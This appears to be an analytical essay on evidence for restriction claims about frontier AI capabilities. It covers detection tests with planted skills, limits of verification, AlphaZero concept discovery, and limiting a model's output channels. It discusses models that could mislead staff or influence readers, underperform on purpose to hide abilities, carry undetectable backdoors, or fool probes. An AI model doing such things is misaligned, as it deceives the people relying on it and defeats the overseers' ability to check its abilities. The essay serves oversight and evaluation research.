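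On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that further tests had shown that Astra did reach this level. OpenAI released the model on September 3 with stronger protections (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). If the company had taken its early uncertainty as evidence that Astra lacked this ability, it would have been wrong.

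The wording of company policies has also changed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. While the risk that AI systems sabotage the work of people who rely on them is merely plausible, the argument can rely heavily on the systems' limited abilities. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, developers will probably have to add monitoring, restrictions on what the systems can access, and evidence about how they tend to behave. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) likewise starts from a model too capable for an inability argument, so its developer has to show that the safeguards reduce the risk to that of a less capable model without them.

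A developer who relies on safeguards must also show they are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not cover contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026.

Tests can also stop being informative as models improve. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it was less confident than before in an assessment of an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer detected increases in ability, according to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

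### Seven requirements for a restriction claim

These arguments and cases suggest that a restriction claim should meet seven requirements:

1. **A scoped claim.** The developer states the conditions of access and what result would refute the claim, and uses each term in one sense. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns of arguments in which "uplift" means something stricter in the main claim than in the claims that support it.
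2. **Measured detection rates.** The developer plants the knowledge in other models and reports how often its methods find it, and how often they raise false alarms. The searchers should not know which models have the knowledge.
3. **A list of blind spots.** For each form of knowledge that a method would miss, the developer names another method that covers it or admits that none does.
4. **Provenance evidence.** The records cover every stage of training. If the developer says that it removed the knowledge, it should compare the cost of restoring it with the cost of teaching it to a model that never had it. Google DeepMind's paper treats equal costs as the ideal.
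5. **A safety margin.** The tests allow more reasoning, samples and fine-tuning than anyone will have in use. A margin in the test score alone may be too small, since one change of software raised GPT-4 Turbo's score 20-fold.
6. **Outside review.** The reviewers have no financial interest in the result, see the transcripts and can publish their disagreements.
7. **An expiry date.** The claim lapses after a fixed period, or sooner if someone publishes a better search method.

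Nobody yet knows how large the safety margin should be. Anthropic's early policy called for a sixfold buffer, but in October 2024 the company replaced it with a general requirement to match the efforts of potential adversaries. It explained that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the right buffer with confidence. Barnett and Thiergart add that buffers depend on warning signs appearing before the dangerous ability, and that the two might appear together.

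Outside review matters because developers have reasons not to find the capabilities they test for. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, in Anthropic's own view, its earlier policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. The evaluation organization METR (2026) found, in the original version of its review, that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion. An inadequately supported conclusion can still be true, but a regulator should not rely on it until the developer supplies better evidence.

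The expiry date works only if the developer can still act when it arrives. Clymer suggests repeating the tests as elicitation techniques improve, which is useful as long as the model stays on the developer's servers. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, it cannot recall them. Riegler and colleagues therefore argue that developers must do the elicitation before releasing such models. They also want developers to publish their results as lower bounds, with the conditions under which they obtained them.

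### Applying the standard to the chemistry model

The numbers in this example are invented. The company sells version 2.1 with a limit of 2,000 words of reasoning per answer. With 20,000 words, the model scores 28% on the 2,000 questions about people's reactions, and the 95% upper limit on its true score is about 29.7%. The company can therefore claim that the model scores no more than 30% even with ten times the reasoning customers can use. It cannot claim a margin larger than tenfold, because the score rises to 34% with 200,000 words.

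The company also cannot say that the model knows nothing. A model that only guessed would score 28% or more on 2,000 questions about once in a thousand tries, so the result at 20,000 words suggests that the company's model can work out a few of the answers.

To test for the ability to influence readers, the company trains 80 small models on chemistry documents. The training data for 40 of them also includes material that teaches this skill, and the company confirms with volunteer readers that those 40 learned it. An outside team that does not know which models were taught the skill finds it in 39 of the 40 and wrongly reports it in two of the other 40. The team then applies the same tests to version 2.1 and does not find the skill.

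The company starts from even odds that version 2.1 has the skill. The failed search multiplies the odds by (1/40)/(38/40), or 1/38. The search of the training documents only halves them, because ordinary manuals can also teach a model about readers. The company concludes that the probability is about 1.3%.

The regulator makes a more cautious calculation. The tests missed one skilled model in 40, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate as high as about 11%. The regulator also allows a 5% chance that, if version 2.1 has the skill, none of the tests can find it. With the same evidence from the documents, the probability that version 2.1 has the skill is about 8%.

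Suppose that lightly supervising a model that can mislead staff would be 50 times as bad as needlessly supervising one that cannot. Kaur's rule then permits less supervision only if the odds that the model has the skill are at most 1 in 50. The company's estimate meets this limit, but the regulator's does not. The regulator has good reason to use the more cautious figure, because the company chose which forms of the skill to plant, and the small models may not store the skill the way version 2.1 would.

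Testing more models with planted skills would not be enough to change the decision. Even if the methods never missed a planted skill, the 5% allowance for blind spots would leave the probability at about 2.6%. The company would have to reduce that allowance, for example by testing whether readers miss more errors when the model chooses the order of the results.

Until then, the strongest sentence the company may assert is:

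> Version 2.1, as we sell it, showed no ability to influence readers in tests that detected this ability in 39 of 40 small models trained to have it. It also scored no more than 30% on our four-option test of predicting people's reactions, even with ten times the reasoning we allow in use. This statement expires on June 1, 2027, or sooner if someone publishes a better search method.

The company should publish the list of blind spots with this sentence. The evidence does not justify less supervision, so laboratories should keep checks that work even if the model can influence its readers. For example, a technician could compare the instrument logs with the safety protocol before reading the model's report.

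## Whether any finite search is enough for a system that outperforms its testers

The regulator's estimate of 8% relied on people who could teach a skill to 40 small models and confirm that the models had learned it. People may be unable to do either when a system is better than all its testers at the subject. Such systems have existed in chess for decades, and the proofs described earlier suggest that they now exist in parts of mathematics. A developer who claims that such a system lacks some knowledge has to ask whether testers could find that knowledge even with unlimited time.

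### One prompt among 10⁹⁴

Suppose a model shows a piece of knowledge in response to exactly one prompt out of *M*, and the testers have no idea which. If they try *q* different prompts, the chance that the right one is among them is:

P(found) = *q*/*M*

Trying the prompts in a different order would not help, because each is equally likely to be the right one. For prompts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, *M* is 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, and each extra token multiplies it by 50,000. Testers who tried a billion prompts a second for a billion years would have a chance of about 3 × 10⁻⁶⁹ of finding the right one. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) give the general form of this limit in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*. Someone who can only send inputs and read outputs may have to try a number of inputs proportional to the total to prove a claim about every possible input.

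The search is far easier if many prompts work. If one prompt in a million brings out the knowledge and the testers choose prompts at random, three million failures are enough for 95% confidence that it is absent. But the testers would also see three million failures if only one prompt in 10⁹⁴ worked, so they need some other reason to believe that prompts would bring out the knowledge more often than that.

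### Proving a claim about every input at once

Testers who have the parameters can use a verifier instead of trying prompts one by one. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no input in a given range leads to a given output. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that this is hard in general. For networks of ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, deciding whether any input within stated limits produces an output within stated limits is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution is quick to check, but a fast method for every case would also solve a large class of hard problems. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

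The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In a puzzle called 3-SAT, each clause lists three conditions, and the solver has to set a group of true-or-false variables so that every clause contains at least one true condition. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. One ReLU unit can then check a clause with conditions *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃:

*y* = 1 − max(0, 1 − (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃))

The result is 1 if any condition is true and 0 if none is. With *n* clauses, the results add up to *n* only if the variables solve the puzzle. A verifier that could always tell quickly whether some input makes the network output *n* would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. Anyone who has such an input can confirm it by running the network once, but nobody knows a comparably short way to prove, for networks in general, that no such input exists.

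This is a result about the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues then verified properties of 45 networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 ReLU units, each of which can be on or off, so a naive method might have to examine 2³⁰⁰ combinations (about 2 × 10⁹⁰). Their method could ignore many of the units. They used it to prove, for example, that the system always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away.

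Verifiers have improved since then but are still far from handling a large language model. The largest network in the 2026 verification competition had 138 million parameters, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Some of the tasks for that network allowed only one pixel of an image to change. Another set of tasks used two small transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, a complete verifier eventually gives a definite answer, but the time it needs can grow exponentially. An incomplete verifier is faster but may return "unknown", which is not evidence of absence.

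A verifier for images can check every picture that differs from a given one by a tiny amount, but *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) points out that token sequences have no similarly convenient set of small variations to check. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verified how a specially constructed model of GPT-2's size closes quotation marks, but only for a declared set of prompts, and it reports a counterexample from outside that set.

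A verifier also needs the claim to be written as a formula. Katz and colleagues could write one for "the score for this advisory never exceeds 1,500", but nobody has written one for "this report makes its reader less likely to check the results". So even a perfect verifier could not yet settle the chemistry company's claim.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can build a network whose behaviour on secret inputs no efficient test can find.

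### Answers that testers cannot produce or recognise

Fine-tuning can fail if the demonstrations are worse than the model's own best work, and with a superhuman system they may always be worse. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a type of security flaw that no human has discovered. Developers have no examples of such flaws to train on, so they cannot train a model to reveal that it can find them.

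People can narrow the gap by taking more time. Redwood Research notes that a person can spend a week producing or judging an action that takes an AI agent five minutes. Demonstrations may therefore fall short only when a system is far ahead of people. But a system that is mediocre overall can be far ahead in one respect. Redwood's example is a model that recognises the owner of an anonymous Twitter account by writing style, which a tester in a hurry would be unlikely to do.

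Testers may also see a correct answer and mark it wrong. If a model that has the knowledge gives a correct answer with probability *p* on each attempt, and graders recognise a correct answer with probability *r*, each attempt detects the knowledge with probability *pr*. Suppose *p* is 0.2 and the regulator starts at even odds that the model has the knowledge. If the graders recognise every correct answer, 20 recorded failures lower that probability to 1.1%. If they recognise one in 20, the same 20 failures lower it only to 45%. If they lack the idea behind the answer and so never recognise it, *r* is zero and no number of recorded failures lowers the probability, even though the model may be giving the correct answer.

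Finally, a search includes only the tests that someone has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model also trained on genomic data might identify biological threats that people have missed. A tester who has never imagined such a threat will not write a question about it or label examples for a probe.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess is one of the few areas where researchers can study knowledge that people lack. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that probes could read many human chess concepts from its activations. Such probes may miss much of what a strong program uses. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports that human concepts could be read from a different, grandmaster-level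 network with up to 85% accuracy in early layers but only 50 to 65% in deeper ones.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that do not appear in human play. They did not need to know in advance what the concepts were:

1. They compared two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, and chose positions where the two disagreed about the best move. Whatever explained the difference was probably something AlphaZero had learned late in its training.
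2. In each position, AlphaZero's search considers many sequences of moves and prefers one. The researchers looked for a list of weights *v*, most of them zero, for which *v*·*z*⁺ is higher than *v*·*z*⁻ at each step. Here *z*⁺ is the activations along the preferred sequence and *z*⁻ is those along an inferior one. AlphaZero's own preferences took the place of human labels.
3. They found other positions that fitted the same weights and used some of them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves there. A useful concept should help this student with positions it has not seen. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
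4. They checked whether they could reconstruct the weights more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from those of human grandmasters. This removed another 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves for the same puzzles, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or explanations for the concepts. The table shows how often they chose AlphaZero's move.

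| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The puzzles may have varied in difficulty, and seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged the players to look for odd moves in general. All four players followed the same course, so the study cannot show how much they would have gained from other AlphaZero positions. Schut and colleagues did make that comparison with the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned much more from the concept positions than from random ones.

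One puzzle shows how easily a grader could miss a success. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further, to attack, then brought it back to the same square after Black pushed a pawn to drive it away. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which later let White give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still come out ahead, although by ordinary principles the detour looks like a wasted move. If the grandmasters' first answers had been the answer key for all 52 puzzles, AlphaZero would have scored 25%.

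The study is therefore evidence that a system can have knowledge that the best human experts lack, and that people can find some of it. It does not estimate how much they missed. The method looks only for concepts that a simple weighted sum can express, and nobody has a complete list of AlphaZero's concepts to compare with the results. The method also relied on AlphaZero's reliable preferences between moves and on a large record of expert human play, and a tester looking for new ways to influence readers would have nothing equivalent to either.

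### Reasons to expect better than the worst case

The limit of *q*/*M* applies to knowledge that appears in response to only one prompt, as it might if an adversary had hidden it. Ordinary training tends to produce knowledge that helps with many different texts, so it should appear in response to many prompts. This is a good reason not to treat 10⁹⁴ as the size of a typical search. But several of the blind spots described earlier arose by accident, including the answers that Gemma never gave in 1,000 samples and the tendency of models to recall facts in only one direction.

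A sudden leap in performance is also less likely when each new model has scored only slightly higher than the last. Redwood Research adds that a model would have trouble underperforming on purpose by exactly the amount needed to stay on a smooth curve. Models also tend to fail on harder problems before easier ones, so an unusual pattern of failures could reveal deliberate underperformance. However, test scores can follow a smooth curve even if the tests have missed the same skill in every model so far. For an unfamiliar skill, such as altering one's own activations to fool a probe, nobody knows what score to expect.

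AI auditors could search far more widely than people. In a scheme that Redwood Research outlines for use during training, one model proposes the strategies that people would suggest after long thought, and another checks whether the system carries them out competently. If performance looks suspiciously poor, a person steps in. But an auditor trained to suggest what people would suggest shares many of their blind spots, and a more independent auditor may report findings that people cannot judge. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the original methods would miss the knowledge in 10% of the models that have it, and that auditors would find it in 60% of those missed models. A regulator who starts at even odds that a model has the knowledge could then lower that probability to no less than 3.8%, however many searches fail, compared with 9.1% without the auditors.

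The most useful reply is that people can often check an answer they could not have found. A computer can check a formal proof, and a chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Testers can also score the earlier test with errors planted in reports without understanding how the wording distracts readers. This makes *r* close to 1 for outcomes that somebody has decided to measure. But the model may still not show the skill during the test, and testers will miss outcomes that nobody thought of or that take too long to appear, such as staff gradually ceasing to check the model's work over a year.

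### When nobody can measure the blind spot

All four replies give reason to think that *s*, the share of cases in which the knowledge sits in a blind spot, is smaller than in the worst case, but none supplies a number. A regulator who starts at even odds and relies only on search results needs *s* to be 2% or less to reach the earlier limit of 1 in 50. By the rule of three, establishing that would take about 150 independent models that have the knowledge, with the search succeeding on every one. If people lacked the knowledge themselves, they could not plant it in those models or confirm that the models had it.

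A partial substitute is to test the search in a case where some people know the answers. Chess amateurs could search a program for concepts that grandmasters understand but they do not, and the grandmasters could count what the amateurs missed. This would measure the miss rate for a known gap in skill. Applying that rate to a system that outperforms everyone would still require assuming that searches do not get much worse as the gap widens.

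A finite search of an open-ended set of prompts therefore cannot prove that a superhuman system lacks knowledge of a subject. It can make the absence more probable, but a developer cannot say by how much without a defensible estimate of *s*. Testers who can recognise and teach the relevant skills are in a better position, since they can at least measure how often their methods fail.

### What a developer could rely on instead

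If search is not enough, a restriction claim needs support that does not depend on the testers' skill. The proof about the random key still holds, because no amount of intelligence can recover information that a system never received. Storage limits also still apply, but a system that outperforms experts is likely to be so large that these limits rule out little.

Training records are weaker evidence that knowledge is absent from a system that outperforms its testers than from an ordinary model. AlphaZero developed many concepts that human chess players use, even though its training contained no human games. Similarly, a system that learns by trial and error which reports people approve could come to understand its readers without any text about psychology. Training records can still support a claim that the system lacks arbitrary facts, because it could not have discovered those by practice.

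The remaining option is to limit what the system can receive and send, so that the safety argument no longer depends on what it knows. Suppose conventional software draws up 16 routes for making a chemical, a superhuman model picks one, and the software writes the report from a fixed template. If the choice is the model's only output, and its timing carries no information, the model conveys at most four bits per request, because 16 is 2⁴. It cannot choose a flattering phrase or decide where to mention a safety problem. It could still pick a dangerous route, so chemists would have to approve all 16 beforehand.

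These limits must be in place before testing begins. Barnett and Thiergart warn that training a powerful misaligned system, or using it inside the company, could already be dangerous. The chemistry company would also lose part of its product, since customers could no longer ask the model to explain its choice. In return, it could replace the claim "the model knows nothing about human psychology" with "the model writes nothing that the staff read", which an inspector can check by examining the conventional software.
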